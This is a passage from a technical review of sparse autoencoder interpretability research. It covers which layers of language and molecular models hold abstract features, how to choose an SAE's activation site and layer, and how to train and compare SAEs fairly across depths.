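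Averaging can probably pick up useful words before the model has combined them, whereas a summary token contains little until attention brings information to it. Neither result carries over directly to SAEs, which normally train on individual tokens. In the main comparison of encoders, choosing the best layer for each task would have beaten the last layer by only three points on average.

### Molecular encoders

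Molecular encoders turn a molecule into a vector, which a simpler model can use to predict properties such as toxicity. In *Unlocking Chemical Insights*, Pinto (2025) tested every layer of five encoders on 22 such tasks. An intermediate layer beat the last one in 81% of the 110 encoder-task combinations, and the average improvement was 5.4%. Pinto then removed the layers after a given point in each encoder and trained the rest on the task. Encoders cut at an intermediate layer beat the full encoder in 71% of combinations, with an average gain of 8.5%.

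These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem because, as in the comparison by Skean and colleagues, any of several earlier layers can beat the single last one. The encoders have 12, 15, 5, 5 and 4 layers, so if all layers were equally good, an earlier layer would still win by chance in 84% of combinations, slightly more than Pinto observed. The average gains are also too high, because Pinto picked the best layer by its score on the test data.

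Better evidence that the layers really differ is that those that scored well without further training also tended to score well after it, with a median correlation of 0.60. But the best layer was not consistently in the middle. In Uni-Mol, which has 15 layers, layer 3 beat the best published result on one task, and layer 13 did so on another after further training. These results give chemists good reason to test several layers, but they do little to show which account of why depth matters is right.

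### Four stages in language models

Lad and colleagues, who studied 16 models from five families, give the most detailed version of the argument for language models. They propose four stages, each with its own measurable signs, which extend the three zones that Anthropic researchers described in 2022.

In the first stage, detokenization, attention concentrates on nearby tokens and the model joins word pieces into words and names. In the second, feature engineering, the model builds features that depend on context. This stage was located using probes trained to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in "river bank" and "robbed bank". Their accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then fell.

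They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step directly to an intermediate activation, skipping the remaining layers. The predictions were still very uncertain through the early and middle layers. The word's meaning therefore became readable at an earlier layer than a confident prediction of the next word.

The third stage, prediction ensembling, starts about halfway through the model. Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens begin to appear there and are most common at about 85% of the depth. Many seem to contribute to the same prediction. In GPT-2 XL, a probe that combined several such neurons predicted whether the next token would end in "-ing" better than any single neuron did. In the last stage, residual sharpening, neurons that lower the probability of unlikely tokens become dominant. Running a block of later layers twice made the model more confident,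 which fits this description.

These stages would put the most abstract layers at or somewhat before the midpoint. Odonnat and colleagues had some success reading language models slightly later, always at 60% of their depth. This gave 86% of the improvement over the last layer that using the best location for each task would have given.

Changing how a model moves information between tokens doesn't seem to remove the peak. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports layer-by-layer probes on seven 18-layer language models, including some that use limited attention windows or alternatives to standard attention. Probes for information that a model had to retrieve from earlier text typically did best in intermediate layers. This suggests that the objective matters more than this part of the architecture, although the probes tested retrieval, which is not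 the same as abstraction.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some of the strongest contrary evidence. Information about wording was hardest to recover across a broad band of middle layers, as the argument predicts. But scores on tasks such as classification and text similarity were often lowest in the same band, and rose again only nearer the output. A layer can evidently lose information about wording without representing meaning better. The low scores conflict with the mid-depth advantage that Skean and colleagues found on similar tasks, and the reason is unclear.

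### Are the middle layers redundant?

In their best-known experiments, Lad and colleagues deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones. To delete layer $\ell$, they set its contribution to zero, so that $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1}$. To swap two neighbours, they ran layer $\ell+1$ before layer $\ell$. The altered models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. Changes to the first layer and, in some models, the last did the most damage.

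Swapping neighbouring middle layers did less harm than deleting one. If each layer needed features that the previous layer had just computed, swapping them should have been very damaging. The result is therefore evidence against every layer being one step more abstract than the last, but it is compatible with broader stages that each span many layers.

It is also what one would expect if the middle layers do similar work. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured the angle between a token's activation before and after each layer. In Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turned the activation by nearly 90 degrees, while the middle layers each turned it by roughly 26 degrees. This held for 99.6% of tokens. In deeper models, each middle layer turned the activation less.

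They propose that the layers act like a group of people whose separate estimates are averaged. Suppose each of $\ell$ layers contributes $1/\ell$ of a required change and makes an independent error $\varepsilon_i$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of the total error is

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}\varepsilon_i\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{\ell}.$$

Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss that depends on depth $\ell$ should fall as $1/\ell$. If layers instead took small steps along a smooth path, it should fall as $1/\ell^3$ once training has finished. Liu and colleagues estimated an exponent of $1.2 \pm 0.3$ from about 200 data points from the Chinchilla language models, much closer to 1 than to 3. They note that other mechanisms could produce the same exponent.

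Layers can be redundant and still form stages. Liu and colleagues accept that layers may form groups with different functions. In their example, they scrambled the name in "The Space Needle is in downtown", then restored one activation at a time to see which ones brought back the answer "Seattle". The ones that did formed an earlier group at the name and a later group at "downtown". If averaging happens within each group, neighbouring layers in the same stage should give similar SAE features, and choosing the right stage should matter more than choosing the exact layer.

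### Do later layers compose new features?

If later layers kept combining features into more complex ones, the most abstract features might be near the output. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for signs of this, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B working on school maths problems. They measured the cosine similarity between each layer's update and the residual stream it was added to. A value near zero suggests that the layer writes something new, a negative value suggests that it erases existing content, and a positive value suggests that it strengthens that content. Most layers in the first half tended to erase content. The sign changed near the middle, and later layers mainly strengthened existing content while making smaller changes relative to the stream.

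They also skipped a layer for all tokens up to some position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping an early layer changed the computations for later tokens considerably, but skipping one in the second half changed them very little. Yet the later layers were about as important as the early ones for predicting the current token. These results fit the idea that the first half builds features that other tokens can use and the second half finalises the model's prediction.

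Csordás and colleagues found that harder problems did not make the model use more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) reports the same result for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained for long step-by-step reasoning. Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps between the layers of a shallow Qwen model and a deeper one, and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. The deeper model seemed to spread the same work over more layers. This is a reason for SAE users to go by relative depth rather than layer number when applying a layer choice from one model to another in the same family.

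These studies do not rule out new features in later layers. Csordás and colleagues point out that if a layer strengthens old features while writing new ones, the new ones may not show up in the cosine. Averages over many tokens can also hide the cases where depth matters. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that when a factual answer spans several tokens, the first token needs more layers than the rest. On multiple-choice questions, models identified the options in the first half of the network and settled on an answer in the second. Some of the later computation may involve judgements about meaning, not just wording.

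### Estimating where the middle begins and ends

The same measurements give a cheap way to find the approximate edges of the middle in an unfamiliar language model:

1. Run a few hundred varied passages through the model and save the residual stream after every layer. Leave out the first token of each passage, because its activation behaves unusually.
2. Plot the average angle between $h_{\ell-1}$ and $h_\ell$. The middle begins roughly where the large early turns give way to small, steady ones.
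3. Plot the average cosine between each layer's update, $h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$, and $h_{\ell-1}$. The layer where it changes from negative to positive is an early estimate of where the middle ends.
4. Apply the logit lens at every layer and compare its predictions with the model's final ones. Hu and colleagues use two cut-offs: the layer where the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, drops below half its maximum, and the layer where the overlap between the top five tokens first exceeds 0.3. These give later estimates.
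5. Repeat the measurements on a different kind of text, and distrust any boundary that moves a long way.

Estimates of where the middle layers end can differ widely. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, Hu and colleagues obtained relative depths of 0.64, 0.93 and 0.96 on a test of everyday language. On school maths problems, the first estimate rose to 0.75 and the other two stayed the same. Someone looking for abstract features could treat the layers up to about 0.64 as the middle and those between 0.64 and 0.93 as a transition. The curves are worth checking as well as the cut-offs, because the KL rule put the boundary for one small reasoning model at 0.07 on the maths problems and at 0.75 on everyday language.

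None of these steps measures abstraction directly, so it is useful to check the layers they select with a probe trained on one wording or language and tested on another. The logit lens may not apply to a network that does not output tokens. In that case, a nearest-neighbour test on a few hundred labelled examples can show whether the representations of a category's members move apart again before the output. In a classifier they may never move apart, and then the range of layers to select has no upper edge.

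## Choosing the activation site and layer for a sparse autoencoder

Someone with a rough range of promising layers still has to choose a layer and an activation site, which is the vector inside that layer to train the SAE on. It makes sense to choose the site first, because it determines what "a feature at layer 12" means.

### Four sites in a layer

If $a_\ell$ is what the attention block at layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream and $m_\ell$ is what the MLP adds, then

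$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell.$$

An SAE can be trained on the attention output $a_\ell$, the MLP output $m_\ell$, the residual stream $h_\ell$, or the MLP's neurons, whose values the MLP combines to produce $m_\ell$. The attention output contains what the layer brings in from other positions, and the MLP output contains what the layer's MLP computes at the current position. The residual stream accumulates these outputs across layers. A latent from the MLP output at layer 12 therefore describes something layer 12 does, whereas a latent from the residual stream may describe something that layer or any earlier one did.

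The sites also differ in size. An SAE with $n$ latents that reads $d$ numbers has about $2dn$ weights, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output each have 768 numbers per token, while the MLP has 3,072 neurons. An SAE with 24,576 latents therefore needs about 38 million weights for each of the 768-number sites and 151 million for the neurons. Templeton and colleagues gave this smaller size as one reason for training on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet.

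The number of layers a user can train SAEs on depends mostly on the size of the model. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* reports that training one SAE of that width took about 3 hours. An earlier 20-hour run had cost perhaps $10, so at the same rate all 12 layers would cost less than $20. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs on Google's much larger Gemma 2 models. They used over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. Activations for 8 billion tokens took up about 100 tebibytes for a single site and layer of the 9-billion-parameter model. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding all the features in every layer of a large model would take much more compute than training the model.

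Sites also differ in how much reconstruction errors harm the model's predictions. Researchers test this by replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction during a run and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next token. Lieberum and colleagues found that residual-stream SAEs did the most damage, even though they reconstructed about the same share of the variance as SAEs at the other sites. They suggest that this is because the residual stream carries the output of all earlier layers, while one block's output is only a small part of it. If the stream has a squared length of 100 and an MLP's output has a squared length of 4, a 10% error adds a squared error of 10 to the stream but only 0.4 to the MLP's output. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports the same ranking for the Gemma 3 models.

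The ranking may not hold for every model. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on three sites in Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and found that the attention output did worst. Attention was read before its final linear step in the Gemma models and after it in Qwen, which may explain part of the disagreement. The damage is also a poor guide to which site has the best features, because replacing the residual stream affects far more of the model and is therefore a harder test.

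### Features spread over several layers

The residual stream has another advantage over the output of a single block, because it combines what successive layers add. Training does little to confine each feature to one layer, and Templeton and colleagues believe that large models spread many features over several, which they call cross-layer superposition. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) explains how this could arise. Because every layer adds to the same stream, two neighbouring layers can work almost in parallel. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, it can split one step between two of them.

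Suppose the MLP at layer 10 writes a feature at strength 1.2 and the MLP at layer 11 adds another 0.8 in the same direction. SAEs on the two MLP outputs would find strengths of 1.2 and 0.8, but later layers respond to the total of 2. An SAE on the residual stream after layer 11 would find that total. One on the residual stream after layer 10 would find only 1.2, because the residual stream at any point includes what earlier layers wrote but not what later layers will add.

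Splitting a feature across layers could also make an abstract feature look concrete. If layer 10 wrote the feature mainly for English text and layer 11 mainly for French, an SAE after layer 10 would find what looks like an English feature, while an SAE one layer later would find one that looks multilingual. It is therefore safer to place the SAE a little after the layer where a concept first becomes readable than exactly at that layer.

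It is unclear how common cross-layer superposition is. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reads and reconstructs several layers at once, on all 18 layers of a model. Most of its features were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually. They note that this fits cross-layer superposition but has other explanations, such as one layer producing a feature and the next amplifying it. *fmxcoders* reports that in standard crosscoders, the decoder weights spread evenly over layers, but only one or two layers on average drive each latent. A latent that appears to span many layers may therefore depend on very few.

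Some indirect evidence comes from SAE reconstruction errors. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* reports that removing the SAEs' residual-stream errors destroyed Gemma 2 2B's performance on a grammar task, and that restoring a narrow group of SAE features from the later middle layers fully recovered it. One hypothesis is that the errors contain partly formed features that later layers complete. The investigation stalled before this could be tested with a crosscoder.

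### Reading the neurons directly

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that individual neurons are worth reading when finding circuits. Until recently, most researchers assumed they were too polysemantic for that. A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for a particular behaviour. The researchers studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the answer, kept the top ones and set all the others to their average values.

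About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. Neuron circuits were about as small as circuits made of SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP output, which needed circuits about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons work better because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately and does nothing comparable to each output coordinate.

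Subject-verb agreement is a narrow grammatical task, and a small circuit doesn't prove that each neuron in it has a single meaning. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued for that stronger claim in October 2026. IBTimes UK, in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, reports that in a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, nearly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activity, taken separately) had one main job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning was too loose.

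Neurons need no training, so a user can read them at every layer without choosing one in advance. They also introduce no reconstruction error, but they show only what the MLPs compute. A user who wants to learn everything a model represents about a sentence at some depth, including what attention has moved there, still needs the residual stream.

### Which layers people chose, and why

Templeton and colleagues chose the halfway point of Claude 3 Sonnet. For much the same purpose, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, took activations from five sixths of the way through GPT-4 and three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small. They wanted a layer near the end, which should contain many features, but not so near that it was specialised for predicting the next token. The table compares these choices with those behind the main open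 collections. Its entry for Llama Scope follows He and colleagues' description.

| SAEs | Layers | Main reason given | Basis for the depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Halfway | Abstract, interesting features seemed likely there | Expectation |
| GPT-4 | 5/6 of the way | Many features without next-token specialisation | Expectation |
| GPT-2 small, OpenAI | 3/4 of the way | The same | Partly a comparison |
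| GPT-2 small, open collection | All 12 | To study how features build on earlier ones | Full coverage |
| Gemma Scope | All in the 2B and 9B models | To allow circuit analysis across layers | Full coverage |
| Llama Scope | All in Llama 3.1 8B | To extend such collections to another family | Full coverage |
| Gemma Scope 2 | All in five sizes of Gemma 3 | To analyse computations that span layers | Full coverage |
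| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | All in the 1.7B and 4B models, 0–8 in the 8B | To provide a resource for instruction-tuned models | Full coverage, except in the 8B |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasons are both plausible, but they favour different layers. The residual stream accumulates content, which favours reading it late. According to the argument from inputs and outputs, preparation for the next token eventually displaces the meaning, which favours reading it earlier. The disagreement is about when this displacement starts. OpenAI read GPT-4 at almost exactly the depth where Lad and colleagues found the most neurons promoting particular next tokens in other models, so that layer may be specialised for next-token prediction. Even so, Gao and colleagues found latents there that respond to the same concept in several languages, so abstract features are not confined to the middle layers.

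Their only layer comparison was in GPT-2 small, and its results depended on the measure:

- Reconstruction error was lowest in early layers and rose with depth, except for a drop at the end.
- The damage from substituting the reconstruction grew with every layer, including the last ones.
- Short token patterns explained the latents best in early layers.
- Single latents were better at predicting labels such as topic and language in later layers.
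- Removing a latent affected fewer possible next tokens in later layers.

The token-pattern result fits the idea that early features are mostly token-level. The narrower effects of later latents are weaker evidence about the features themselves, because a change made near the output has fewer layers in which to spread. None of these measures shows that three quarters of the way through is better than halfway. An early trial settled the choice, because SAEs on the last layer looked worse than SAEs on layer 8 (three quarters of the way through, counting the 12 layers from 0). The comparison therefore supports avoiding the last layer of GPT-2 small, but it provides little evidence about the best depth in GPT-4.

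Reconstruction quality is a particularly misleading way to choose a layer. In the open GPT-2 collection, the SAE at layer 0 explained 99% of the variance and the one at layer 10 explained 91%, so choosing by this number would favor the layer nearest the raw tokens. The pattern also differs between models. In Qwen3-1.7B, He et al. found that replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions did little damage in the first two layers, much more around layers 2 to 4, and gradually less in deeper layers.

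Even collections with SAEs at every layer offer more options at some depths. Lieberum and colleagues trained their widest SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with about a million latents each, only at layers 5, 12 and 19 of 26. In the larger models, they also chose layers at roughly a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth. McDougall and colleagues trained a wider range of SAE sizes and sparsity levels at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the depth. The Gemma Scope 2 team recommends the residual-stream SAEs at those four depths to users who want features connected to a model's behaviour. These are sensible places to look, but spacing SAEs across the model covers several possibilities without establishing which depths have the best features.

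The choice of site and layer often depends on which trained SAEs are already available. The Qwen3-8B SAE release covers only layers 0 to 8 of the residual stream, so anyone who wants an SAE for a middle layer of that model has to find one from another source or train it.

### A guide by purpose

The best site and layer depend on what the user will do with the latents. The depths in this table are for language models. They are judgements from the evidence so far, because nobody has tested them as general rules.

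| Purpose | Site | Layer | Worth checking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown concepts | Residual stream | Relative depth of about 0.4 to 0.7 | Where probes start to transfer between wordings or languages |
| Monitoring a known property | Residual stream | Anywhere its probe accuracy has levelled off | Whether a probe on the raw activations does just as well |
| Steering | Residual stream | Soon after the concept becomes readable | The effect at two or three layers |
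| Tracing a computation | Neurons or transcoders | Every layer | Whether a small circuit reproduces the behaviour |

When the goal is to find concepts, the lower limit on layer depth excludes layers that are still combining tokens into words and phrases. The upper limit is less strict because a later layer may well contain the same concepts, although more of an SAE's latents there may relate to predicting the next token.

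Monitoring is less demanding because the user already knows what to look for. If the property stays readable from layer 12 to layer 24, the exact choice of layer hardly matters. The user may not need an SAE either, since classifiers on the raw activations did at least as well in the evaluation that Peng and colleagues discuss. An SAE is more useful when the user also wants to find warning signs that nobody thought to label.

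Steering changes a model's output by strengthening or weakening a latent. Later layers have to carry out the change, so the latent should not be too close to the output. Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half of a model have little effect on its computations for later tokens. A change made there may therefore affect the next word but have little effect on how the model processes the rest of the text. This is an argument for steering around the halfway point or a little before, provided that the concept is already readable there.

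Tracing a computation requires many layers, and training a separate residual-stream SAE at each one produces duplicate latents. Lindsey and colleagues give an example with two features present at five successive layers and a third, computed from them, present at the last three. SAEs at each layer would produce $2 \times 5 + 3 = 13$ latents for three features, and most of the links between them would show only that a feature had persisted. Transcoders avoid much of this duplication because they predict an MLP's output from its input through sparse latents, so they represent what the layer computes rather than everything that passes through it. The Gemma Scope 2 team recommends transcoders for tracing computations, but the results of Arora and colleagues make it reasonable to try the MLP neurons first.

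### Three SAEs for a 26-layer model

Suppose a new language model has 26 layers, numbered from 0, and no released SAEs. Someone who wants to find abstract concepts in it can train only three SAEs. All three should be trained on the residual stream and have the same number of latents.

The measurements that need little compute come first. In this hypothetical example, the residual stream's direction stops changing sharply after layer 3, and at layer 16 the layers' updates begin to strengthen what is already in the stream. The performance of probes trained on English text and tested on French improves until layer 10, then stays level until layer 22.

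The first SAE should go on layer 12. The concepts have been readable for two layers by then, which leaves some margin for features that take the model several layers to compute, and the shift towards the output has not begun. Layer 11 or 13 would probably work as well. The other two SAEs should not go next to the first, because they would probably find many of the same latents.

The second autoencoder should go on layer 19, which is past the shift at layer 16 but within the range where the probes do well. Training it there tests OpenAI's expectation against Anthropic's. If its latents are as abstract as those from layer 12, the middle layers of this model do not hold unusually abstract features.

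Layer 5 is a good place for the third SAE, although the probes suggest that few of the concepts are readable there. Without an early SAE, the user could not tell whether the information in the layer 12 latents was computed in the middle layers or was in the residual stream almost from the start. Lieberum and colleagues also trained their widest SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, another 26-layer model, at layers 5, 12 and 19, so the user could compare latents with published ones at the same depths. One pass through the first 20 layers supplies the activations for all three SAEs.

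A user who only wants to find as many concepts as possible, and doesn't need to compare depths, could move the SAE from layer 5 to layer 15 or 16. The plan should also change if probe accuracy levels off at a different layer. For example, if the user wanted to detect wrong sums, accuracy might not level off until layer 17. Layers 18 and 21 would then be better places for two of the SAEs, with layer 12 as the early comparison.

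## Training sparse autoencoders at several depths for a fair comparison

Suppose someone trains SAEs at layers 5, 12 and 19 of the 26-layer model, and the layer 12 SAE has the most abstract latents. The middle of the network may hold more abstract features, but the layer 12 SAE may also have more latents active on each token, or fewer that never fire, and either difference could change how abstract its latents look. Training all three SAEs with identical settings does not rule this out, because the same setting can have different effects at different layers.

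### The steps of training

The first step is to run text through the model and save the activations, using the same tokens for every layer. Lieberum and colleagues left out padding and the start and end markers. They also shuffled the activations in groups of about a million, because neighbouring tokens come from the same passage and an unshuffled batch would cover very few subjects. They guessed that a perfect shuffle would make little difference, but did not check this systematically.

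The second step is to normalise the activations, whose lengths can differ by orders of magnitude between layers. Lieberum and colleagues divided all the activations at a layer by one number, chosen so that their mean squared length was 1. Settings tuned at one layer then worked more reliably at another. After training, they rescaled the SAE's weights so that it could take raw activations as input. Gao and colleagues instead rescaled each token's activation to length 1, which also removes differences in length between tokens.

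The SAEs should have the same width (number of latents) at every layer. Wider SAEs reconstruct activations better at the same L0, and a broad latent in a narrow SAE can split into several specialised latents in a wider one. Extra width at one layer could therefore make its features look more specialised.

The next choice is the activation function, which determines which latents are active. Let $p_i$ be the encoder's score for latent $i$, $z_i$ the latent's final strength and $E$ the squared reconstruction error, with every decoder direction of length 1. The four common choices are:

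- **ReLU with L1:** $z_i = \max(0, p_i)$, and training minimises $E + \lambda\sum_i z_i$.
- **TopK:** $z_i = \max(0, p_i)$ for the $K$ highest scores on each token and 0 for the rest, and training minimises $E$.
- **BatchTopK:** $z_i = \max(0, p_i)$ for the $KB$ highest scores in a batch of $B$ tokens and 0 for the rest, and training minimises $E$.
- **JumpReLU:** $z_i = p_i$ if $p_i > \theta_i$ and 0 otherwise, and training minimises $E + \lambda \times (\text{number of active latents})$.

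TopK activates the same number of latents for every token, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU can activate more for a complicated token than for a simple one. After training, BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold, so a token's active latents no longer depend on what else is in the batch. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent, using an approximate gradient because the number of active latents changes in jumps.

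JumpReLU SAEs can also be trained toward a chosen L0. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) does this with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between L0 and its target. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes SAEs trained with a quadratic L0 penalty and a second penalty on latents that fire on a large share of tokens.

Training then adjusts the weights one batch at a time. Lieberum and colleagues used batches of 4,096 activations and raised the sparsity penalty gradually from zero over the first 10,000 steps. They also rescaled every decoder direction to length 1 after each step.

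The last step is to count the dead latents, usually defined as those that have not fired in the last 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues found that about 2% of latents were dead in their SAE with 1 million latents and 65% in their SAE with 34 million. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead when they took no precautions. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding an auxiliary loss, which trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) applies such a loss to the 256 dead latents with the highest encoder scores.

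The number of dead latents can vary with depth and sparsity. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports that BatchTopK SAEs trained on synthetic data had more dead latents at low L0. Many of these latents did fire, but too rarely to be detected in the test, so the dead-latent count should cover the same number of tokens at every layer.

### Why a fixed penalty weakens as activations grow

Suppose the activations at a later layer are $c$ times as long as those at an earlier one and otherwise identical. Multiplying every latent by $c$ gives the same reconstruction at the new scale. The squared error grows from $E$ to $c^2E$, but the sum of the latents, $S$, grows only to $cS$. With ReLU and L1, the loss becomes

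$$c^2E + \lambda cS = c^2\left(E + \frac{\lambda}{c}S\right).$$

The factor of $c^2$ outside the brackets does not change which solution minimizes the loss, so the later SAE trains as if its sparsity coefficient were $\lambda/c$.

A single feature shows why L0 then rises. If the feature has strength $s$ and a latent with activation $z$ points exactly along it, the loss is $(s-z)^2 + \lambda z$. The loss is lowest when $z$ is $s - \lambda/2$, or zero if $s$ is at most $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the latent stays at zero for any feature weaker than 0.05, so a feature with a strength of 0.04 is lost at the earlier layer. If activations are three times as long at the later layer, the same feature has a strength of 0.12 and its latent becomes active, which raises L0 even though the features are the same.

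JumpReLU's penalty weakens even faster, by $1/c^2$, because the number of active latents does not grow with the activations. TopK and BatchTopK avoid the problem because $K$ sets L0 directly.

*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* shows the effect in practice. All 12 SAEs had 24,576 latents and the same L1 penalty, and their activations were not normalised to a common scale. The table gives the results for half the layers. The unaltered model's loss was 3.3.

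| Layer | L0 | Latents alive | Variance explained | Model loss with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2 | 80.0% | 99.15% | 3.32 |
| 3 | 25.8 | 86.3% | 96.97% | 3.48 |
| 6 | 49.7 | 100% | 93.90% | 3.44 |
| 9 | 71.1 | 100% | 92.05% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 53.8 | 100% | 91.12% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 59.2 | 100% | 93.30% | 3.57 |

In the post's summary, L0 rises from 5 in the first layer to 70 in the ninth SAE, but the post's table lists 12.2 for the first layer. The post credits Georg Lang with pointing out that activations grow with depth, so the fixed penalty has less and less effect. This probably explains much of the rise, which therefore isn't good evidence that later layers represent more features at once. The growth in activations does not explain why L0 falls after layer 9, because the total strength of the active latents kept growing up to the last layer.

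The number of live latents differed too. The layer 0 SAE had the same nominal width as the layer 9 SAE but only about 19,700 live latents. The code for reviving dead latents also had a bug, which someone pointed out to the author after the SAEs were released.

### Two measures of reconstruction quality

Variance explained compares the SAE's error with the error from always predicting the average activation, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$:

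$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\sum_k \|\mathbf{x}_k - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_k\|^2}{\sum_k \|\mathbf{x}_k - \boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2}.$$

The rise in model loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation is

$$\Delta = H(\hat{\mathbf{x}}) - H(\mathbf{x}),$$

where $H$ is the model's average loss.

Some papers, including *Aligned Training* (2026), instead report the share of loss recovered, $(H_0 - H(\hat{\mathbf{x}}))/(H_0 - H(\mathbf{x}))$, where $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. Gao and colleagues warn that this can make a poor SAE look good, because setting the whole residual stream to zero raises the loss enormously. Their largest GPT-4 SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with its reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute.

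Variance explained and the rise in loss can rank layers differently because they weight errors differently. For a small error $\mathbf{e}$, the rise in loss is roughly

$$\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{e} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{e}^{\top}Q\,\mathbf{e},$$

where $\mathbf{g}$ and $Q$ are the first and second derivatives of the model's loss with respect to the activation. Variance explained depends only on the length of the error relative to the spread of the activations. The rise in loss also depends on the error's direction, because later layers rely on some directions far more than others. Both derivatives change from layer to layer, so errors of the same size can do very different amounts of damage.

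Among sparse autoencoders trained on layers 3, 9 and 11 of GPT-2 small, the one at layer 3 explains the most variance and the one at layer 9 the least. But loss rises least at layer 9, by about 0.15, compared with 0.18 at layer 3 and 0.27 at layer 11. The autoencoders do not have equal L0, which may account for some of the difference.

The measures can also disagree when the target L0 is the same at every layer. He et al. found that their SAEs explained a large share of the variance throughout Qwen3-1.7B, even at layers 2 to 4, where substituting the reconstruction was very damaging. Increasing L0 from 80 to 160 generally reduced the damage but had little effect on variance explained.

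### Massive activations and the middle layers

Variance explained has another problem, mostly in the middle layers. The work on attention sinks found that a few tokens, often just the first, have enormous activations there. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied how these activations affect SAEs by training TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on the middle layers of ten language models, usually with five random seeds each. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data.

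In these layers, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component or PC1. The SAEs reconstructed this direction almost perfectly. If PC1 accounts for a share $w$ of the variance, then

$$\text{total share unexplained} \approx (1-w) \times \text{share unexplained outside PC1}.$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

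PC1's share of the variance depends strongly on depth. In Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, it was 10% at layer 0, 59% at layer 2, 91–93% from layer 3 to layer 7, and 45% at layer 10. In untrained copies, it was about 4–5% at every layer. If SAEs at layers 0 and 4 both captured PC1 fully but missed 20% of the remaining variance, the layer 0 SAE would appear to explain 82% of the total variance and the layer 4 SAE 98.7%.

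This can change how published SAEs compare. The table uses Delisle and Tan's measurements of three Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, each with about 131,000 latents.

| Layer (of 42) | L0 | Variance explained | Variance explained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 49 | 82.7% | 82.0% |
| 21 | 58 | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| 35 | 51 | 77.9% | 76.8% |

On the usual measure, the middle-layer SAE scores about as well as the early-layer one and better than the late-layer one. Outside the first principal component, it scores worst of the three, even though it uses the most latents.

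Massive activations also affect which latents an SAE learns. Let $\mathbf{v}$ be the direction of PC1 and $\mathbf{u}$ any direction at right angles to it. An SAE can rebuild $a\mathbf{v}$ with one latent that points along $\mathbf{v}$, or with two latents that point along

$$\cos\theta\,\mathbf{v} + \sin\theta\,\mathbf{u} \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\theta\,\mathbf{v} - \sin\theta\,\mathbf{u}.$$

If both latents have strength $a/(2\cos\theta)$, their $\mathbf{u}$ parts cancel and the reconstruction is exact. TopK favors neither solution as long as there are spare latents, and almost any $\mathbf{u}$ works. SAEs with different seeds therefore tend to cover PC1 with different sets of latents, which Delisle and Tan call tiles.

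Tiles can look very important because they will appear near the top when latents are ranked by the damage from removing them. At $\theta = 60°$, removing one latent leaves a squared error of $a^2$, the same as removing both. When only one is removed, three quarters of that error lies along $\mathbf{u}$, where the original activation had no component.

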